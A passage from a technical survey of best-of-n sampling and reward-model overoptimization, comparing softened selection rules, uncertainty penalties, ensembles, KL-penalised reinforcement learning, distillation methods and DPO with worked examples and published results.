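3. Return the first one accepted, or an extra base-policy sample if none is.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. With β at 0.05, only the top response has a positive weight.

With the best β, regret is proportional to √(Cη²), which matches the lower limit up to constants. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large n, so gold reward may still decline from an early peak but can't fall below the guaranteed level. The method needs on the order of 1/η samples, while best-of-n at its best setting needs η^(−2/3). For η = 0.001, that is about 1,000 samples instead of 100. The best β depends on C and η, so in practice the operator needs some gold labels to set it.

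Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and chemistry questions, drawing 20,000 responses per prompt. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Chi-squared rule, best β | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
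| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

The rule helps most with the weakest reward model, but the comparison favours the rule because the researchers tuned β while fixing n at 8,192. Many of the differences in the full set of tests are also within statistical error. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks have right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible on such tasks.

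### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring the reward model's error and the method's success differently. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They replace squared error with pairwise error, which is how often the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two base-policy responses is better. A tie under only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement. For success, they use win rate against the base policy instead of average gold reward.

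They argue for pairwise error because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while squared error also depends on their scale. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so it isn't clear that the size of a gold reward means anything beyond the order it implies.

Let η_p be the pairwise error. Best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n, so selection can multiply the disagreement by at most n. This leads to

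$$\text{win-rate regret}\;\lesssim\;n\,\eta_p\log\frac1{\eta_p}+E_L(\pi^*),\qquad L=\frac{n}{\log(1/\eta_p)},$$

where E_L(π*) is the total amount by which π* gives responses more than L times their base-policy probability. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million answer, E_L is only 0.0009 at L = 100. Failing to find that answer costs very little in win rate.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can guarantee a win-rate regret below a constant times the smallest value of Lη_p + E_L(π*) over all L. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. By the same measure, the chi-squared rule can be worse than a simpler alternative by any factor.

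The two papers are compatible because they measure success differently. The earlier lower bound relies on problems where rare responses greatly affect average gold reward but hardly change the win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small regret in average gold reward. When rewards are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

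Sriraman and Block call the earlier suboptimality an artefact of the assumptions behind it. This seems fair for creative writing or chat, where people can only say which answer they prefer. It is less convincing where rare failures do serious harm, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each. Sriraman and Block also make a good practical point against the chi-squared rule, which is that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

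Large n still causes overoptimization under this measure, since the first term grows with n. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing n responses and returning one at random from the top n/L by proxy score. With n = 1,000 and L = 50, the rule picks from the top 20. This is close to a quantilizer, which samples from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution. The density ratio stays at about L as n grows, and extra samples only make the cutoff more precise. The operator still has to choose L. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

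### Choosing n from labelled responses

The theoretical formulas for n contain quantities that nobody has measured for a real system, as does the rule of Aouad and colleagues that ties n to the number of relevant preference comparisons. Khalaf and colleagues instead set n from data with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a collection of responses with both proxy and gold scores, and it converts the proxy scores into percentiles. If g(u) is the average gold reward at percentile u, best-of-n earns the integral of g(u)·n·u^(n−1). Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

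$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0 .$$

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 the boundary is near the 90th percentile. A slight increase in n moves probability from responses below the boundary to those above it, and the equation gives the n at which this shift stops helping.

Solving for a single n is safe only if the gold curve has one peak. The curve can turn more than once even when gold reward is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point. For example, if gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else, best-of-n averages 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. Their claim holds if gold reward rises with the percentile and then falls without rising again. An operator with enough labels can avoid the problem by plotting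 the whole curve with the pooled estimator.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy reward equal to the gold reward except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relation. With the top 5% reversed, softening the selection by the best amount gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also tested small proxy models (44 million parameters) on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a larger reward model for the gold scores. Wherever gold reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak, and where the proxy was harmful from the start, the best setting was the base policy.

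HedgeTune needs direct information about true quality, but only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the gold scores from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The selected n then guards only against errors that the chosen scorer doesn't share. A single n for all prompts will also be too high for some and too low for others.

### Soft best-of-n

Instead of always returning the top scorer, an operator can make high scores merely more likely to win. Soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n responses and returns response i with probability

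$$\frac{e^{\hat r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\hat r_j/T}},$$

where T is called the temperature. As T approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. At a very high temperature every candidate is equally likely, so the output is an ordinary base-policy sample.

For the four responses from the chi-squared example, the rules divide the probability as follows.

| Proxy score | Best-of-4 | Random pick from the top half | Soft best-of-4, T = 0.2 | Chi-squared rule, β = 0.2 |
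|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Soft best-of-n and the chi-squared rule depend on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so they lose an advantage of ordinary best-of-n, which depends only on the order. Doubling every score has the same effect on soft best-of-n as halving the temperature, so a temperature chosen for one reward model can't simply be carried over to another.

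At a fixed temperature, more samples bring soft best-of-n closer to the tilted policy, the base policy reweighted by e^(r̂/T). For proxy rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

$$\frac1n\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2T}\right).$$

At T = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.04 nats. At T = 0.05, the numerator is about 120 million, so the bound is too large to be useful at any practical n. The paper also proves that the 1/n rate is the best possible in general.

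Selection pressure therefore levels off at an amount that T controls, whereas in best-of-n it keeps growing with n. The proof holds for whichever reward the rule uses, so it doesn't show that the reward is a good one. If the tilted policy at that temperature already overoptimizes a faulty proxy, drawing more samples only brings the output closer to that policy.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* adds true quality to the analysis. Its measure of reward-model error depends on the temperature:

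$$T\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\!\left[e^{(\hat r-r)^2/T}\right].$$

At high temperatures this measure is close to the mean squared error, and as T approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error on any response. For a reward model that is perfect except for an error of size 1 on one response in a thousand, the measure is 0.001 at a very high temperature, 0.03 at T = 0.2, 0.31 at T = 0.1 and 0.93 at T = 0.01. Gentle selection therefore depends on the reward model's average error, and hard selection on its largest errors. The paper reports theoretical and experimental evidence that softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

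Khalaf and colleagues propose another soft rule, Best-of-Poisson, which makes n random. For each prompt, it draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest score. If the reward is the percentile, this closely approximates the tilted policy. At equal average proxy reward, the two policies' KL divergences from the base policy differ by less than 0.01 nats. In the synthetic test, gold reward still rose and then fell as μ increased.

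These soft rules can all run without gold labels, but choosing T or μ well requires them. HedgeTune can set either parameter from the same labelled responses it uses to choose n.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

If a reward model fails mainly on responses unlike its training data, an operator can mark such responses down. Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call caution. It selects the response with the highest value of

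$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where α measures how unfamiliar the response is and λ, here, sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty in this way is known as pessimism in reinforcement learning. Unlike the chi-squared rule, which limits the whole output distribution, caution adjusts each response's score separately.

To obtain α, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses from the base policy. The network predicts badly on text unlike its training examples, so its squared prediction error serves as α. Training requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels.

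Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base policy and trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions. They compared caution with ordinary best-of-n and with a rule that ignores the reward model and picks the response with the smallest α. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best n up to 512 and then at n = 512.

| Test set | Best-of-n | Caution | Smallest α only |
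|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduces the decline at large n but doesn't remove it. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising with n throughout, although its table shows a fall of 1.5 points. On the two harder sets, dropping the reward model worked best. An operator can't know this without some gold labels, so the method still needs them to set λ, though not to train the predictor. On GSM8K, at least, λ didn't need fine adjustment, since 0.6 and 0.8 both gave a final accuracy above 80%.

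At λ = 0.8, the penalty gave a final accuracy of 81.0% when the predictor learned the reward model's features and 74.9% when it learned those of a randomly initialised network. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely but led to worse selections, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution had also ignored an instruction about how to write the final answer, so the penalty may improve accuracy partly by favouring correctly formatted answers. That would help less on tasks without a fixed format. The penalty could also reject a response that is unusual because it is very good.

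### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the 2023 study by Coste and colleagues, tested two cautious ways to combine the scores. One uses the lowest score from any model, and the other subtracts a penalty for differences between the scores from their average. With a synthetic gold reward, these rules almost eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n.

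Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't remove it, because the members make similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even then the members shared some errors.

Shared error limits how much averaging an ensemble can help. Suppose quality has variance 1 and each member's error has a shared part and a private part, each with variance 0.5, with quality and all the error parts normal and independent. Averaging k members leaves the shared variance at 0.5 and reduces the private variance to 0.5/k. By the formula for independent noise, the real fraction of the proxy gain rises from 50% with one member to 62.5% with five, and it cannot exceed 66.7% with any number of members.

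Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. If every member learned from the same preference data that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a long, empty answer, and there will be little disagreement to penalise. An ensemble needs no gold labels beyond the comparisons used to train its members, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. Agreement between members is weak evidence of quality, because they may all be making the same mistake. To find such mistakes, the operator needs gold labels for some of the high-scoring responses on which the members agree.

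## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared at equal KL

Every rule described so far leaves the language model's weights alone and gets better answers by drawing extra samples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that a single sample from the new policy tends to score well. Both methods raise the proxy reward and move the output away from the base policy, so researchers often compare them by plotting reward against KL divergence. Best-of-n does very well on these plots, partly because it uses KL efficiently and partly because KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

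### The policy that KL-penalised training aims for

The objective of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. It is the tilted policy, which multiplies each response's base-policy probability by the exponential of its scaled reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

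Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π_β/π_base) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π is the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the only optimum. It also solves the problem with a fixed KL budget when β is chosen so that the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base policy equals that budget.

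The same algebra shows that a policy that matches the optimum's reward at the same KL must behave similarly to the optimum. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that if a policy stays within the KL budget and its average reward is at most ε below the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β.

### How the two policies weight responses

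Best-of-n and the tilted policy both reweight responses according to their scores alone. Best-of-n multiplies a response's density under the base policy by n·u^(n−1), where u is the response's score percentile, and the tilted policy multiplies it by e^(r/β)/Z, where r is the score. Best-of-n therefore depends only on the order of the scores, while the tilted policy also depends on the gaps between them.

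Suppose the scores are standard normal under the base policy. The tilted policy's scores are then also normal, with a mean of 1/β and a standard deviation of 1, and its KL divergence is 1/(2β²). Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, and its scores have a mean of 2.34 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. At the same KL divergence, the tilted policy has a mean score of 2.52. The table shows how much each policy changes the frequency of individual responses.

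| Score, in standard deviations above the base average | Density ratio, best-of-64 | Density ratio, tilted policy at 3.17 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 | about 1,000 |

At equal KL, the tilted policy keeps more of the base policy's ordinary responses than best-of-64 does, but it also amplifies the highest-scoring responses far more. Best-of-64 never makes a response more than 64 times as likely as it is under the base policy, while the tilted policy's density ratio has no upper limit when scores are normally distributed.

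Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, if scores never tie and n is at least 2, best-of-n and the optimal policy of KL-penalised reinforcement learning are identical only when the score equals a constant plus β(n−1) log u. Here β is the KL coefficient and u is the score's quantile under the base policy. Such scores have a hard maximum, with most responses close to it and an exponential tail below. Whatever the score, best-of-n is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a KL coefficient of 1/(n−1).

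The match can only be approximate for a language model, which has finitely many responses of a given length. For d equally likely responses with log-percentile scores, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy is roughly

$$\frac{n}{8(n-2)\,d^2}.$$

With n = 10 and only 100 possible responses, this is already below 0.00002 nats. But there is no reason to expect real reward models to produce scores of exactly this shape.

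### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

When scores are normally distributed, best-of-n achieves 91% of the tilted policy's gain in average score at n = 2, 93% at n = 64 and 94% at n = 1,000, at equal KL. The shortfall at n = 64 is 0.18 standard deviations. The KL divergence of best-of-64 from the tilted policy is therefore 0.44 nats by the identity above, so the two policies differ even though their average scores are similar.

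Best-of-n does better still when the measure of success is win rate. Gui and colleagues prefer this measure because, as Sriraman and Block also argue, preference data fix only the order of the rewards. A policy's win rate against the base policy is the average percentile of its responses. Maximising it for a given KL is therefore the problem already solved above, with u as the reward. The solution reweights the base policy by e^(cu) for some positive c, and with W for its win rate and K for its KL divergence,

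$$W=\frac{(c-1)e^{c}+1}{c\,(e^{c}-1)},\qquad K=cW-\log\frac{e^{c}-1}{c}.$$

Choosing c so that K equals the KL divergence of best-of-n gives the following comparison.

| Samples n | KL in nats | Win rate of best-of-n | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. It shrinks as n grows because nearly all of the selected samples then come from near the top of the range, where log u is close to u − 1 and u^(n−1) therefore has almost the same shape as e^((n−1)u).

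These figures assume continuous responses. Beirami and colleagues examined the discrete case with the earlier example of three responses, A, B and C. Their average percentiles, with ties counting half, are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two, which doesn't match its own definition.) Tilting by these percentiles to the same KL as best-of-2, 0.145 nats, gives the policy in the last column.

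| Response | Base policy | Best-of-2 | Tilted policy at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| B | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| C (best) | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| Win rate | 50% | 62.6% | 63.2% |

At equal KL, the tilted policy returns the best response more often than best-of-n does, and the worst one slightly more often. Beirami and colleagues plot win rate against KL for the whole family of policies and find the same pattern, with curves that nearly coincide even though the policies visibly differ. At n = 10, the win rates are 82.8% and 82.9%.

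These results all concern the reward used to select samples. A method that is nearly optimal at maximizing a proxy reward is also nearly optimal at exploiting the proxy's errors, so the results don't show that best-of-n gives better answers by gold reward.

### Results for very long responses

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilted policy also converge in average reward, under the strong assumptions that the language model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each token. If the KL budget grows in proportion to the length of the response and n is the exponential of that budget, the difference in average reward divided by the length goes to zero as responses get longer.

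Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a reward that adds up contributions from neighbouring contexts. This is closer to a real language model. They prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy, divided by the number of tokens, tends to zero. The total divergence could still grow, but only more slowly than the length.

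The result is hard to apply directly because it requires so many samples. At 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token response has a total budget of 30 nats, so n would have to be about 10¹³. There is some evidence that short responses behave similarly. In an example that Yang and colleagues computed, with three possible tokens and ten-token responses, best-of-3 produced average token frequencies very close to those of the tilted policy. But a reward model's score for whether an argument is valid isn't a sum of scores for each token, so the theorems don't cover it.

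### A measured frontier

Reinforcement learning aims for the tilted policy but may not reach it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, measured the shortfall. They start from the formula r = β log(π_β/π_base) + β log Z and average it once over the tilted policy and once over the base policy. Subtracting the two averages gives the tilted policy's exact gain in reward:

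$$\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big].$$

The older idea that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence K isn't valid in general, but it holds for normally distributed scores. Both divergences are then 1/(2β²), and the gain is 1/β, or √(2K). The claim that the idea has been disproved is therefore too broad.

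One can estimate this limit without training a model by drawing many responses from the base policy, weighting each by e^(r/β) and taking the weighted average of their scores. Subtracting the unweighted average estimates the gain, and a similar calculation estimates the KL divergence. Repeating this for many values of β traces the frontier.

The researchers did this with 10,000 responses per prompt on two tasks. The first was to give safe answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful responses. The base policy was Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the reward model had the same architecture. The second was to summarise Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models as both policy and reward model. They compared the frontier with three methods:

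- best-of-n, with n from 1 to 10,000;
- proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of the studies described here, which limits how far each update can move the policy;
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt.

Each training algorithm was run with 13 to 15 combinations of settings on each task. The table gives the largest gain in proxy reward at KL divergences up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summaries, with its share of the estimated limit in brackets.

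| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.187 (48%) |

One PPO run on summaries reached 0.214, but the researchers set it aside because its results were too noisy. In their plots, best-of-n is on or near the frontier at every KL value, and both training algorithms are well below it.

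The agreement at the top of the range is weaker evidence than it looks. As β approaches zero, the weighted average puts all its weight on the highest-scoring response in the pool, so the estimated limit becomes the best of 10,000 samples, which is what best-of-10,000 returns. A larger pool might have raised the estimated limit there. The middle of the curve is more informative because pools of 1,000 and 10,000 responses gave almost the same frontier.

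Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning has a structural limitation. Results from two algorithms on two fairly small models can't establish that, and a better-tuned run might close some of the gap. A trained network also has to handle all prompts with one set of weights, while best-of-n adapts to each prompt separately. The experiment scored each method with the same reward model that the method had optimized, so the results don't measure overoptimization.

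### How a policy can spend KL without changing its reward

Some of the gap comes from changes that the reward model doesn't notice. The KL divergence of any policy splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{scores under }\pi\,\|\,\text{scores under }\pi_{\mathrm{base}})+\text{average divergence among responses with equal scores}.$$

The second part is zero for best-of-n and for the tilted policy, because both change the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor. All of their KL comes from changing the distribution of scores. A trained policy can also shift probability between responses that score the same.

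Suppose a response contains ten places where the base policy chooses between two equally good wordings with equal probability, independently each time. A policy that always picks the first wording has a KL divergence from the base policy of 10 log 2, or 6.9 nats, the same as best-of-2,800, but its proxy and gold rewards are unchanged. Reinforcement learning can easily cause such drift because it makes every token of a high-scoring response more likely, including tokens that didn't affect the score.

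Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. At a KL of 5 nats, for example, best-of-n and reinforcement learning don't put the same pressure on the reward model.

Another problem is that the KL divergence of a trained policy usually has to be estimated from a limited number of samples. Gui and colleagues point out that training against such an estimate may exploit its errors. In their experiments, policies with similar estimated KL produced responses of widely different lengths. Best-of-n avoids the estimation problem because an upper bound on its KL divergence can be calculated from n.

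### What happens to gold reward

The experiment that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022 also tracked gold reward during reinforcement learning. They trained the policy with PPO against the same proxy reward models, mostly without a KL penalty. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d\big),$$

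where the two coefficients come from fitting the curve and β_RL has nothing to do with the price of a nat. The parabola for best-of-n has d where this formula has log d, so gold reward falls more slowly after its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)=\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*.$$

Under reinforcement learning, gold reward returns to the base policy's level at e times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The corresponding KL factor for best-of-n is 4. Larger reward models did better with both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α_RL fitted all reward model sizes, so only β_RL had to change. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without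 this flaw, but those either predicted reward less accurately at larger distances or needed an extra coefficient.

#### Two ways to read the comparison

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to raise the gold reward and before that reward began to fall. The paper attributes this to how each method searches. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy left by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

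The ranking changes when the horizontal axis shows proxy reward instead of KL, and the two methods' curves become much more similar. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a higher proxy score to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reaches a higher peak. On this evidence, a developer who wants to stay close to the base policy would prefer best-of-n, while one who only wants the best answers, and can stop training at the right time, might prefer reinforcement learning.

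This evidence comes only from PPO, run with mostly default settings on GPT-3-family models and scored by a synthetic gold reward. The higher peak is one observation from that setup and may not hold for newer algorithms.

#### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a larger penalty gave a higher proxy reward, as expected from the theory of the tilted policy, but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalised policy settled at a smaller KL divergence from the base policy, with the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at that divergence. In these runs, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

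The extra proxy reward was therefore all error, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend strongly on their training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. The researchers don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

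#### Collecting new comparisons along the way

A trained policy allows a remedy that is less natural for a one-off selection: the developer can stop partway, collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each stage covers d/k, and adding up the stages gives

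$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log k\big).$$

Four stages would add about 1.4·β_RL·d to the final gold reward. This assumes that both coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The experiments did not test either assumption, and the formula can't hold for arbitrarily many stages.

### What the samples cost

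Best-of-n uses KL efficiently but requires more computation per query. It needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats, whereas reinforcement learning can reach the same distance through training and then needs only one sample per query. Under heavy use, this difference can outweigh all other considerations, since best-of-64 on a million queries means generating and scoring 64 million responses.

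At moderate n, best-of-n can still be the better choice. OpenAI's 2021 WebGPT project started from a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned to browse by imitating people. Human judges preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

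WebGPT didn't compare the two methods at equal KL or equal computation. The researchers also note that they trained the reward model mainly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, which may have made it less reliable on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning, while best-of-n needed almost none.

### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

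Distillation is meant to combine the two approaches by training a model whose single samples resemble the winners of best-of-n. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, plain fine-tuning on the winning responses would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly. Gui and colleagues found that in practice this fine-tuning used data inefficiently and improved only marginally on the base policy.

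Their own method, BoNBoN, also learns from the response with the lowest score. Under best-of-n, the log density ratio of a response at percentile u is log n + (n−1) log u. Averaging this over the best and the worst of n draws, and subtracting, gives

$$(n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right).$$

BoNBoN trains the new policy so that the log density ratios of the best and worst responses differ by a target amount, which is 18.15 for n = 8, and adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best responses. Since n fixes the target, the developer doesn't have to tune a KL penalty. On a set of conversations that Anthropic collected, with n = 8, the method achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods for the same small change in response length.

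Two other methods minimise the KL divergence of the new policy from the best-of-n distribution. Writing out that divergence for a policy π gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(n)}\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})-(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log u]-\log n .$$

Minimising this is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a KL coefficient of 1/(n−1). Best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy for this same reward. Unlike a raw score, log u is −4.6 at the first percentile, −0.7 at the median and 0 at the top, so the policy gains a lot by avoiding poor responses and almost nothing by chasing extreme scores.

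Amini, Vieira and Cotterell train on this objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2025), estimating each response's percentile from base-policy samples. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines it with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the policy for leaving out responses that best-of-n would return. BOND can also run in rounds. Best-of-4 applied to a perfect imitation of best-of-4 equals best-of-16, and a third round gives best-of-64, so the developer can reach a large effective n with few samples per round. The limits that hold for the first round therefore don't apply to the whole process.

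A distilled policy only approximates best-of-n. It can drift among equally scored responses like any other trained policy, and it inherits the reward model's mistakes.

### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the separate reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on the formula for the tilted policy. If a policy π is the optimum for some reward, then the difference in reward between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

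$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

because the term β log Z is the same for both and cancels. DPO puts this expression into the usual reward-model loss and trains the policy itself on the comparisons. The policy's own density ratios play the part of the proxy reward.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO and two related methods and found that response quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In some runs, the decline began before the end of the first pass through the training data.

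The loss allows this because it constrains only the responses that appear in the comparisons. A policy can lower the loss by making both responses in a pair less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then moves to responses that nobody has judged. Best-of-n can also favour a response unlike any in the preference data, but it raises that response's probability by at most a factor of n.

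### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

The best reward model for best-of-n may be a bad one for reinforcement learning. If a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, best-of-n always returns the sample with the highest gold reward among the n it draws.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on the sizes of the scores. They estimate how small changes in the weights would alter the average score, and these changes have little effect when the current policy's responses all get nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is then very slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can raise the gold reward faster.

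For example, suppose a policy gives answers A and B about equally often and C once in a million responses. C is the best answer and A is the worst. One reward model ranks them correctly, scoring A 0, B 0.01 and C 1. Another wrongly ranks C last, scoring A 0, B 1 and C −1. The typical spread of scores and the training signal favouring B over A are both 100 times larger under the second model. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would make its signal for A and B just as strong, but it would also raise C's score to 100 and make training erratic whenever C appeared.

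How well a reward model spreads its scores also depends on the policy, because the relevant responses are the ones the policy currently produces. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one language model and badly for training another. Ranking accuracy on a benchmark is a better criterion for choosing a reward model for best-of-n than for PPO.

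## How best-of-n compares with a quantilizer

KL divergence is an average over outputs, so two policies can have the same divergence from the base policy but differ in how likely they are to produce a rare, disastrous response. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), instead limits the density ratio of every output. Best-of-n also limits this ratio, although nobody designed it to do so.

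### Taylor's quantilizer

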